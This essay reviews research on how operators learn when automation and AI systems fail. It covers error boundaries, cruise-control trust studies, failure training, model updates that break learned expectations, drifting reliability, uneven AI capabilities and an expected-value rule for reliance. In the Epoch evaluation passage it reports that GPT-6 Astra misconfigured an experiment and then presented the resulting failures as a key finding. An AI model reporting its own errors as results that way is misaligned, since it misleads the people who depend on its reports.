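| Errors on objects that fit the rule | Errors on other objects | Workers choosing correctly | Average gain from accepting other objects |
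|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Rose towards 100% | 4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | Rose towards 100% | 4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | Rose towards 100% | 4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | Stayed near 50% | 1 cent |

Workers could learn the rule when Marvin was sometimes right in its weak area, as long as it was always right elsewhere, although the randomness made learning harder. They hardly improved when errors occurred on both sides of the boundary. A worker who knew and followed the rule would still have made the right choice 85% of the time, so randomness doesn't fully explain the lack of improvement. But errors on both sides reduced the reward for learning. Accepting an object outside the rule earned only 1 cent more than computing, and some workers may have decided that the rule wasn't worth finding.

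The results probably also overstate how well people learn. To remove spam, the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, which may have included honest workers who never learned the rule.

Workers also scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features, since workers had more possible rules to consider. Yet for a given number of visible features, workers did better when the rule involved more of them. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. A rule about small red squares covers fewer objects than a rule about red squares, so workers may simply have had fewer errors to avoid.

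Many real machines resemble the hardest condition. The invented drone sometimes fails even with a good link, so its errors fall on both sides of the boundary. Unlike the workers in the game, though, its operator has a link display that shows which feature to watch. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers choosing between two equally accurate models should prefer the one with more consistent errors, and that such a model may produce a better team even if it is slightly less accurate.

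Generative AI may be harder to learn than any of these machines. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, describe systems that outperform people at some tasks and fail at others, often for obscure reasons. They argue that people misjudge these systems because they apply mental models formed with predictable machines and human colleagues. A colleague who can solve a difficult problem can usually solve an easy one of the same kind, but a language model may fail at the easy one. There is little evidence on how people cope with different kinds of error boundary in AI, as *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) also observes.

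### Learning from experience

Adaptive cruise control is a good test of learning by experience, because many people use it and its failures are fairly regular. It holds a car at a chosen speed and slows down when needed to keep a set distance from the vehicle in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over.

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied how drivers' initial information affects what they later believe. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, gives the details. Fifty-one people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, all with the same cruise control. Before driving, one group of 17 read a correct description of the system, another read an idealised one that left out its problems,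 and the third read one that added problems that never occurred.

With experience, all three groups' mental models moved towards that of the correctly informed group, but their trust changed in different ways. Trust rose steadily among drivers with the correct description, even though they experienced the system's failures. It also rose among drivers given too many warnings, though it started lower. It fell throughout among drivers with the idealised description. A failure seems to damage trust less if the driver already knows about it.

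The drivers also had a visual task to do while driving, and Beggiato used how much of it they did to gauge how alert they were to trouble. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task when a situation was developing that the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description learned to do this only after they had met the problem once, so the first failure took them by surprise. That surprise would be more dangerous on a real motorway than in a simulator.

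With experience, problems that drivers had read about but never met also tended to disappear from their mental models. By the second drive, they were already less alert in situations where they had been warned of those problems. Dropping the problems made their models more accurate in this experiment, because the problems didn't exist. But a driver who has never met a problem can't tell whether the warning was false or the problem is just rare.

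In Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues' *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, a study on real roads, true warnings also tended to fade from drivers' mental models when the drivers didn't encounter the limitations described. Fifteen drivers new to ACC read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their learning, trust and acceptance followed a power law, rising quickly at first and then more slowly, and levelled off after the fifth drive, about 185 km or 3.5 hours in total. Drivers may therefore feel that they know a system after a few hours, while they are forgetting the part of the manual that experience hasn't confirmed. Beggiato recommends periodic reminders, which a car could show on its dashboard display.

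Drivers' knowledge of a system may matter more in an emergency than their trust in it. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that drivers' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, but their trust in it did not. The study had only 26 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. Still, it suggests that asking drivers how much they trust their cruise control is a poor way to tell whether they are ready for it to fail.

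### Why experience misses rare failures

Experience can teach an operator only about failures that occur while the operator is using the machine. If a failure has probability p on each use, and uses are independent, the chance of meeting it at least once in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses, the chance of meeting it in 100 uses is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. Nine out of ten operators with 100 uses behind them have never seen it. The picture for other failure rates is as follows.

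| Failure rate | Chance of meeting it in 100 uses | Uses needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | About 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | About 30,000 |

Operators also don't necessarily learn the conditions under which a failure occurs from seeing it once. The worker in Bansal and colleagues' game needed several losses to learn that small circles were the problem. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 uses, an operator who needs to see it twice to notice what the two occasions had in common has only a 0.5% chance of doing so in 100 uses. Operators can therefore learn about common faults reasonably well from experience, but they learn about rare faults very poorly, and rare faults may be more dangerous because nobody expects them.

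The calculation also shows how little a clean record proves. Suppose a driver is 90% sure that a fault described in the manual exists, and knows that it would occur once in 1,000 uses. After 100 uses without trouble, Bayes' rule gives

(0.9 × 0.905) ÷ (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89

so the driver should still be 89% sure. If the manual had described a fault that occurs once in 20 uses, the same record should reduce the driver's confidence to about 5%. Drivers who drop a warning because nothing has happened may be reasoning correctly about a common fault when the fault is actually rare. A manual that gave the approximate rate could prevent that mistake, although it would not help drivers who had simply forgotten the warning.

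Assuming that failures are independent is optimistic, because failures often cluster in particular conditions. Suppose a machine fails only in freezing fog, which accounts for 1% of its use, and fails 1 time in 10 there. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but an operator who works somewhere warm may never see it fail. If that operator moves to a place where freezing fog is common, their long record of success with the machine will mislead them about how reliable it is there.

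An organisation's operators can together know much more about a machine's failures than any one of them does. If 100 operators each use a machine 100 times, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses will occur about ten times among them. Somebody has usually seen it, and the difficulty is telling the other 90 or so.

### Telling operators in advance

The simplest way for operators to learn where a machine fails is to be told. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers write "behavior descriptions", which give an AI system's performance on particular groups of cases. Developers already discover many of a system's weaknesses in testing, and the descriptions would pass that knowledge on to operators.

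A 2008 experiment by Fan and colleagues provides some evidence that this works. Sixty teams, each with one human operator and two software agents, responded to simulated battlefield threats in six ten-minute scenarios. The agents made systematic errors. Knowing the agents' reliability affected both team performance and how well operators corrected bad recommendations. Experienced operators also accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than inexperienced ones. Fan and colleagues concluded that even a minimal basis for knowing when to trust the agents helped operators use them better. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) cites the experiment for the finding that knowing an agent's reliability can increase trust.

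Bagheri and Jamieson's participants may have gained no clear benefit from reliability figures because they learned only what share of faults the monitor caught. An operator who knows which kinds of case a machine misses can focus on checking those.

### Practising with failures

Operators who know about a weakness may still not watch for it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared a warning alone with a warning plus direct exposure to failures. Twenty-four engineering students learned to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that alerted them to faults, diagnosed the cause and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in training, and the researchers made sure the students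 knew about the misses. For the other half, it worked perfectly.

In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for the first nine faults and missed the tenth. It later missed another fault and misdiagnosed the last one.

| | Warning only | Warning and exposure to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

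The warning alone helped little until the aid had failed. After that, the two groups did about equally well, so the students who had only been warned learned from one real miss roughly what the training would have taught them. With only about a dozen students in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference at the first miss is too large to be due to chance.

The training had no effect on how the students handled wrong diagnoses. About three-quarters of them followed the false diagnosis at the end, in nearly equal numbers from both groups. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse pattern. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the system more often while the aid was silent. Lee and See would call this functional specificity. It is helpful in that a failure in one function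 did not make students distrust the others, but it also means trainers can't rely on one kind of failure to prepare operators for another. Bahner and colleagues recommend exposing trainees to failures of every automated function.

A larger experiment gives a better idea of how long the lesson lasts. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 88 engineering students use a similar aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. All the students then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had met the earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20.4%).

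The early failure sharply lowered students' trust, and they needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain much of it. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. They looked at 97% of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% among students who had seen no failure. This should reassure trainers who worry that showing people failures will put them off a good machine, though the longest sessions lasted only about two hours.

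Checking did not always protect the students. Five of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information that contradicted it, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. They had checked the information without taking it in, and a trainer who only counted their checks would have judged them careful.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes more pessimistically that training and instructions cannot prevent people from favouring an automated aid's advice over other evidence, and that simple practice does not cure complacency, even in experts. The later experiment doesn't really contradict this, because exposure to a failure reduced the number of people who followed wrong advice but did not eliminate them. Practice with a machine that works is also different from practice with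 one that fails, and may well encourage complacency.

Exposure to a failure has to include practice in dealing with it as well as noticing it. Johnson and colleagues trained 30 teams, each with a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, to photograph targets with a simulated drone. They told participants that the pilot was an autonomous agent, but it was a member of the research team following a script. In "calibration training", ten teams learned that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes. When it responded slowly in a practice mission, a researcher prompted them to resend their message. Ten other teams received "coordination training", in which the pilot sent and requested essential information earlier than usual. The rest received only basic training.

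The teams then flew five 40-minute missions with various failures. In some, the pilot misunderstood messages or applied the wrong speed and altitude. In one, a simulated hijacker steered the drone towards an enemy location while sending messages that it was on course. Teams with calibration training reported about as much trust in the pilot after the last mission as after the first, and by the end they reported more trust than the other teams. But they were no better at overcoming the pilot's failures than teams with basic training. Teams with coordination training were better, although they trusted the pilot less.

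Trust can stay stable without being calibrated. The calibration training might have given people realistic expectations, so that later failures didn't surprise them, or it might have taught them to excuse a pilot that kept failing. The results fit either explanation, and the groups didn't differ significantly on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill. Participants also had little use for better-calibrated trust, because only the pilot could fly the drone. They could only keep sending the pilot information or give up. Coordination training gave participants practice in exchanging information promptly, which handling most of the pilot's failures required.

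The calibration training also included only one mild failure, a delayed reply. If the benefit of exposure is as specific as Bahner and colleagues found, there was little reason to expect this to prepare anyone for a hijacking. None of the training helped teams with equipment failures, such as a blank display or a broken message channel, which required them to find new routes for their information.

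### Colleagues, simulators and real flights

Many operators receive no such training and learn from each other instead. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) discusses cars that steer and control their own speed but need constant human supervision. It cites interviews by Chu and colleagues with 26 safety drivers, who sit in automated vehicles and take over when necessary. These drivers relied heavily on informal knowledge from their peers about how the vehicles behaved. They also braked or steered when they anticipated trouble, and took over early.

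Sharing knowledge in this way makes sense because failures are rare, and a group of drivers meets far more of them than any one driver does. But a driver who takes over early doesn't find out whether the vehicle would have coped, so drivers can pass on a mistaken belief about where it fails without anyone testing it. Mukherjee and colleagues also cite the researcher Jack Stilgoe's argument that workarounds like these early takeovers can hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators and make a system seem more reliable than it is. Ordinary owners may also have no experienced colleagues to ask.

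Air forces can organise this learning more deliberately, and American officials are discussing how to do so for drone wingmen, the semi-autonomous aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In July 2026, Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, argued that simulations and training exercises are the next step in building trust between operators and these aircraft (Stassis 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). He said people must "accumulate a basis for trust over time".

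Mark Jbeily, a Navy fighter tactics instructor, puts more weight on real flying. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, he compares it to how the Navy has pilots fire real missiles at test ranges so that they are comfortable with them before combat. He accepts that simulation is needed too, because a drone wingman may be hundreds of miles from the pilot and out of sight, but he thinks "there has to be some element of live flight". Kendall also values field experience, so they differ mainly in emphasis.

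Both discuss trust in general, and the case for simulation is stronger when the aim is to learn particular failures. An instructor can make a simulated drone fail ten times in an afternoon, in conditions that would be dangerous or expensive to reproduce in the air. Simulated practice can also improve pilots' judgement quickly. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) tested 40 French military aircrew in a virtual-reality cockpit. While flying at low altitude, the aircrew judged whether a drone had correctly described a target's position relative to a landmark. Half of the descriptions were wrong. Eighteen of the aircrew then practised at a computer for 45 minutes, judging 160 such descriptions with feedback after each.

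| | Errors before | Errors a day later | Response time before | Response time a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 48% | 25% | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| No practice | 51% | 43% | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

At first, both groups did about as well as chance. Practice roughly halved the trained group's errors, though they still misjudged one description in four. It made them better at checking each description for themselves, but it did not teach them where a drone tends to fail, because the errors in the descriptions followed no pattern they could learn. Skill at checking would still help against failures nobody had predicted, if the aircrew had the time and information to check.

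Simulators reproduce only the failures that their designers know about and have chosen to include. Real flights can expose others, but slowly. A squadron that flew 500 sorties with drone wingmen would have only a 39% chance of encountering a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sorties. Squadrons would need to pool their reports to find such failures, and instructors could then add them to the simulator for pilots who had never encountered them.

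## Failures that are irregular or change over time

A squadron that pools its reports and rehearses known failures in a simulator is preparing for failures like the ones it has already recorded. The case for relying on this kind of learned trust has three premises:

1. The operator has seen the machine fail, or has learned about the failure from someone who has.
2. The failure recurs in the same conditions.
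3. The operator can recognise those conditions in time to act.

If all three are true, the operator can watch for the dangerous conditions and otherwise leave the machine alone. All three are true of the invented drone. Its operator has seen degraded links before, a degraded link reliably makes failure more likely, and a display shows when the link degrades.

Operators cannot always learn or recognize the conditions in which a machine fails. An individual operator may never encounter a rare failure, and may not notice a failure that looks like a success, such as a well-written report with a wrong conclusion. A software update can also cause a machine to make errors in different conditions than before. Some conditions are invisible to the operator. For example, if a drone's image recognition fails on one type of camouflage, the operator's screen may look normal.

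A change in a machine's failure pattern is particularly dangerous for experienced operators. A novice may check everything, but someone who has watched the machine handle the same situation 500 times has good reason to stop checking it there. If an update then makes the machine fail in that situation, the experienced operator is more likely to miss the failure.

### Updates that break what operators have learned

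Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), who also created the assembly-line game with Marvin, asked in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* whether an update that makes an AI system more accurate can make the team perform worse. In their example, a doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital after discharge. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor doesn't know about these errors.

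Programmers call an update backward compatible if older software still works with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people's expectations. Let h₁ be the old model and h₂ the new one, let A(x, u) mean that u is the right action in case x, and let m(x) mean that the user trusts the system on x. The update is locally compatible with that user if, for every x,

m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))

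In words, wherever the user trusted the old model and it was right, the new model is right too. Developers with many users can't track what each one believes, so there is also a stricter, global version that leaves out m(x). It requires the new model to be right wherever the old one was. Few updates achieve this completely, and the compatibility score measures how close they come:

C(h₁, h₂) = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right

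A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors.

The Marvin game shows how a more accurate model can lower the team's earnings. Workers earn 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lose 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Suppose Marvin is wrong about 20 objects in every 100, all of them blue squares, and a worker has learned to compute those and accept Marvin's answers on the rest. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%. The 15 remaining errors could all be on blue squares, or Marvin could get every blue square right and make 15 errors on objects where the worker has learned to accept its answers.

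| Model | Marvin's accuracy | Compatibility score | Earnings per object with old habits | Earnings per object after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | – | 3.2 cents | – |
| Errors stay on blue squares | 85% | 1 | 3.2 cents | 3.4 cents |
| Errors move elsewhere | 85% | 0.81 | 0.2 cents | 3.4 cents |

The figure of 0.2 cents comes from accepting 80 objects, of which 65 are now right and 15 wrong: (65 × 4 − 15 × 16) ÷ 100. Compared with the old model, the worker loses 3 cents per object until they relearn the pattern and gains only 0.2 cents per object afterwards. If relearning takes 20 objects, the worker needs another 300 to make up the loss. A developer who updates the model again before then may leave the worker permanently worse off.

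Bansal and colleagues' paid workers showed the same effect. They judged 150 objects, and after the 75th an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Compatible updates improved the team's performance. Teams given an incompatible update did worse than teams that kept the less accurate model, although their performance later stabilised as workers learned the new pattern. In the worst case from the table, a worker with 75 objects left would have to relearn the pattern within five objects to benefit from the update. A longer game might have favoured the incompatible update, so the experiment shows that relearning reduces performance at first, but not that it is never worthwhile.

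Ordinary training doesn't produce compatible updates by itself. Bansal and colleagues trained logistic regression models and simple neural networks on three prediction tasks, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000, and compared the two versions. The table gives each model's area under the ROC curve, which measures how well it separates the two classes, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

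| Task | Logistic regression, before and after | Compatibility | Neural network, before and after | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict will reoffend | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59, 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Whether a borrower will default | 0.72, 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | 0.68, 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every model improved, but the new logistic regression for hospital deaths was wrong in 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Many real updates are smaller than this jump from 200 examples to 5,000, so they may disrupt users less.

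An update can get a high score and still be dangerous, because the score counts every new error equally. In the doctor's case, the old system is right about 95 patients in 100 and the new one is wrong about 2. Even if both errors are new, the score is 93 ÷ 95, or 0.98. But if elderly patients are a tenth of all patients and both errors fall on them, the new system is wrong about one elderly patient in five, and the doctor no longer checks it on elderly patients. Developers who know roughly where users rely on a system could calculate the score separately for those cases.

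They can also train for compatibility. A model normally learns by minimising a loss, L, that penalises wrong predictions. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty:

L_c = L + λD

where D is the new model's loss counted only on cases that the old model got right, and λ sets how much those cases matter. As they raised λ, compatibility at first improved at little cost in accuracy, and then the cost grew. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, partly because those probabilities were unreliable.

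A developer could instead tell users what has changed, but Bansal and colleagues doubt that this is always practical. Updates may come too often to retrain users each time, and the changes may be impossible to summarise in terms a person can use. Displaying the system's confidence helps only if that confidence matches its accuracy, and often it does not.

### When reliability rises or falls gradually

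A developer can announce an update, but when reliability drifts because a sensor wears out or the seasons change, the operator has to infer the change from results. Small changes are hard to detect quickly. Suppose a machine's success rate falls from 95% to 90%. An operator who knew the old rate exactly and saw every result would need more than 150 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall to 75% would take about 16 tasks.

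Those figures assume that people use evidence as a statistician would. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) casts doubt on this, because people in its virtual-reality experiment responded to changes in a robot's reliability differently from how the probabilities predicted.

Trust may also depend on where reliability starts. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), people judged which of two colours was more common in an image, with advice from an automated aid, over 300 trials. The aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for another. Trust fell in both groups. In a second experiment, the aid's reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust rose.

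The early distrust was sensible because the aid was choosing between two colours and was right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. But trust didn't recover as it should have when the aid became nearly perfect. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using an automated system only once it is reliable enough.

By contrast, trainees in Manzey and colleagues' study regained much of their trust after about 20 correct diagnoses. But they had seen only one early wrong diagnosis from an aid that was otherwise correct, whereas Rittenberg's participants began with a long run of useless advice. Showing a trainee a failure of a good machine is probably much less harmful than giving operators an unfinished machine and improving it while they use it.

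In a follow-up study, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) analysed data from 80 online participants who played geological surveyors, classifying soil from images of blue and orange squares in a 51:49 ratio. Participants gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The aid's reliability rose in 10-point steps between 50% and 100% for half of them and fell for the others. Unlike in the earlier study, trust didn't change significantly in either group.

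Behaviour did change a little. As the study went on, people deferred to an improving aid more often when it disagreed with them, by about 10 points, and to a worsening aid less often, by about 15 points. The aid's reliability changed by 50 points. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. In Lee and See's terms, people's behaviour had poor resolution, and their stated trust had almost none.

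People's final answers became much more accurate as the aid improved, but this is weaker evidence that they adjusted to it. If someone is right with probability p alone, the aid is right with probability r, and the person gives way in a fixed share s of disagreements, their final accuracy is

(1 − s)p + s·r

Someone who defers to the aid 40% of the time would gain 20 percentage points of accuracy as the aid went from 50% to 100% reliable, without changing their behaviour. Rittenberg and colleagues had used performance to estimate dependence on the aid, so Holland and colleagues measured dependence directly.

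Holland and colleagues suspect that the participants also lacked the feedback to judge even their own performance. Without feedback, a person can judge the aid's reliability mainly by how often it agrees with them. Assuming independent errors, a person who is right 70% of the time would agree with a coin-toss aid in 50% of trials and with a perfect one in 70%. That difference amounts to two more agreements in each successive block of 50 trials, which few people would notice.

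Clearer differences in reliability do affect trust. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports average trust ratings of 3.14 for a high-reliability aid and 2.30 for a low-reliability one. Operators of a machine whose reliability drifts would probably benefit from seeing its recent results, because their impressions don't reflect those results accurately.

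### AI that succeeds at hard tasks and fails at easy ones

An AI system's failures can be hard to learn even if nobody updates it. People judge a task's difficulty by what it would demand of a person, but language models are good at much of what people find hard, such as memory, specialised knowledge and long calculation. Training makes their abilities more uneven, because developers can give a model extensive practice at code or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but have no simple way to check whether a chart makes its point. A model may therefore finish a calculation that would take an expert all day and then draw an unreadable chart.

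Standard tests tend to hide this. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. The authors' employer, the research group Epoch AI, instead gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

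The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission, so 65% doesn't mean the models completed two-thirds of the tasks.

Success at one task was a poor guide to success at a very similar one. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. But when the same model designed a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, it produced a graph cluttered with information. A manager who had seen the basic charts might reasonably have trusted the model with the graphic too.

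In another failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone reading only the conclusion would have found it plausible.

In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Operators therefore could not take a top score on the index to mean that a model could do this work unchecked.

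Models with similar total scores can also have different strengths. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the same index, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall on a separate set of 206 professional tasks but was weak at software engineering.

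The type of work can matter more than the choice of model. The data company Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* counts a business task as reliably solved only if a model succeeds in all five attempts. Fable 5, an earlier model, met this standard on 57.8% of tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the same model matched a paid professional on only 15.8% of the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. The tests set different standards, so the gap doesn't measure relative difficulty exactly, but someone who had seen only the Toloka result would expect far too much of the model on the freelance projects.

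Toloka's figure also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time, which an operator needs to know. A model that always solved 58% of the tasks and never solved the others would score about 58%. So would a model with a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, because 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. An operator could learn which tasks the first model fails, but the second model's failures would have no pattern, so the operator would have to check every result or accept one failure in ten.

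Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, which can make the remaining ones harder to learn from. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes using Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden. He reports no major errors, but the first version was dull, and its confident readings of poems didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but detected none of them itself. Mollick was sometimes unsure whether the fault lay in the model, in his instructions or in a difference of taste. An operator who can't tell whether something was a failure can't learn when it will recur. This is one user's experience, though it agrees with Epoch's finding about judgement.

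Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) note in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* that in teams of AI agents, one agent's output often becomes another's input, so errors can grow as they pass along and are hard to trace. An operator who sees only the final result may blame the wrong agent. The paper also describes people swinging between accepting AI advice without checking it and rejecting an accurate system after one visible failure. Both responses treat the system as uniformly good or bad. The alternative is to trust a particular model with a particular task after testing it on that task, as Epoch did in its partial handover of basic charts. The test result applies only to the version tested, and new versions now arrive within weeks.

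### Whether predictability is enough for autonomous weapons

Heather Roff and David Danks argued in *Trust but Verify* (2018) that soldiers need more than a good record of predictable behaviour to trust an autonomous weapon. They distinguish trust based on reliability and predictability, which suits any artefact, from trust between people, which is based on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions. A soldier can trust a comrade in a situation new to both of them because the soldier knows what the comrade cares about. Roff and Danks think that a weapon with real autonomy won't be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war, so soldiers need the second kind of trust. They also think that the usual ways of buying weapons and training people to use them give soldiers no means of developing it.

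One reply is that many uses of a weapon don't require this. According to *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, reliability and predictability are enough if people see such weapons as tools, but weapons seen as moral agents have to meet a higher standard. For example, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship on the open sea engages a few kinds of target for a few seconds at a time, with little else in the sky. Testers can reproduce most of those conditions. The crew need to know when the gun works and when to switch it off, but have no obvious need to understand its values.

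The reply depends on using the weapon only in the conditions it was tested in. Cools and Maathuis warn that even a strong reliability programme can't fully assure performance in the field, because subsystems interact unpredictably and weapons meet unexpected situations. They also describe AI as brittle, meaning that it can fail on tasks only slightly different from those it was designed for. An enemy has a strong incentive to create such situations. The reply is therefore much stronger for the ship's gun than for a drone that spends several hours searching a city for targets, and whether a weapon is acceptable could depend on where it is used.

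Deeper trust may not solve the problem either. Soldiers would have to infer a machine's values from its past behaviour, which again assumes that this behaviour will carry over to new situations. With people, that assumption rests on long experience of human motives, but soldiers have no comparable basis for trusting a system that can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one. Good values would also not prevent mistakes of perception, so a weapon fully disposed to spare civilians could still mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

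## When an imperfect machine is worth relying on

No amount of testing makes a machine perfect, so someone has to decide whether one that sometimes fails is good enough to use. The answer depends on how reliable the machine is, what success is worth, how much harm a failure does and what the operator would do instead. A forecast that is right 80% of the time is good enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but few people would choose a parachute that opens 99% of the time if they could stay on the ground.

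### The reliance rule

Decision theory usually compares options by expected value, which is the average result if the same choice came up many times. Suppose a machine succeeds with probability p. Success brings a gain, G, and failure brings a loss, L. The best alternative, which might be doing the job by hand or postponing it, is worth M on the same scale. Relying on the machine is the better choice when

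pG − (1 − p)L > M

The left side equals p(G + L) − L, so adding L to both sides and dividing by G + L gives

p > (M + L) ÷ (G + L)

The fraction on the right is the reliability above which the machine is worth using. A well-calibrated operator should also use it as the trust threshold, stepping in or declining to use the machine when trust falls below it. For an alarm, p is the predictive value of the signal the operator has just received. The rule assumes that success with the machine is worth more than the alternative. Otherwise, even a perfect machine would not be worth using.

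The threshold varies a great deal with the stakes:

| Situation | G | L | M | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure does little harm | 10 | 10 | 2 | 60% |
| Failure does moderate harm | 10 | 40 | 2 | 84% |
| Failure does great harm | 10 | 190 | 2 | 96% |
| Moderate harm, good alternative | 10 | 40 | 8 | 96% |
| Moderate harm, bad alternative | 10 | 40 | −20 | 40% |

In the last row, a machine that fails more often than it succeeds is only just worth using, because doing without it would be so bad.

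If the alternative is for the operator to do the same job with the same stakes, the gains and losses cancel out, and the rule reduces to relying on the machine when it succeeds more often than the operator would. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed this comparison. The same aid can therefore be worth having for one person and useless to another. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a diagnostic aid clearly improved novices' ability to detect threats but made no significant difference to certified screeners, who were much better than the novices when neither group had the aid. The difference between the two effects narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is only suggestive.

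Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, developed an expected-value method for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. It uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the benefit of each right decision and the harm of each wrong one, and how common failures are. In 10,000 bags, the baggage detector from the earlier example misses 5 threats and gives 495 false alarms. Suppose a person searching by eye would miss 20 threats and raise 99 false alarms. The person is more accurate overall, at 98.8% against 95%, but the detector catches 15 more threats while raising 396 more false alarms. The detector is therefore the better choice if missing a threat is more than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm, as it surely is in an airport.

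### Knowing a weakness instead of removing it

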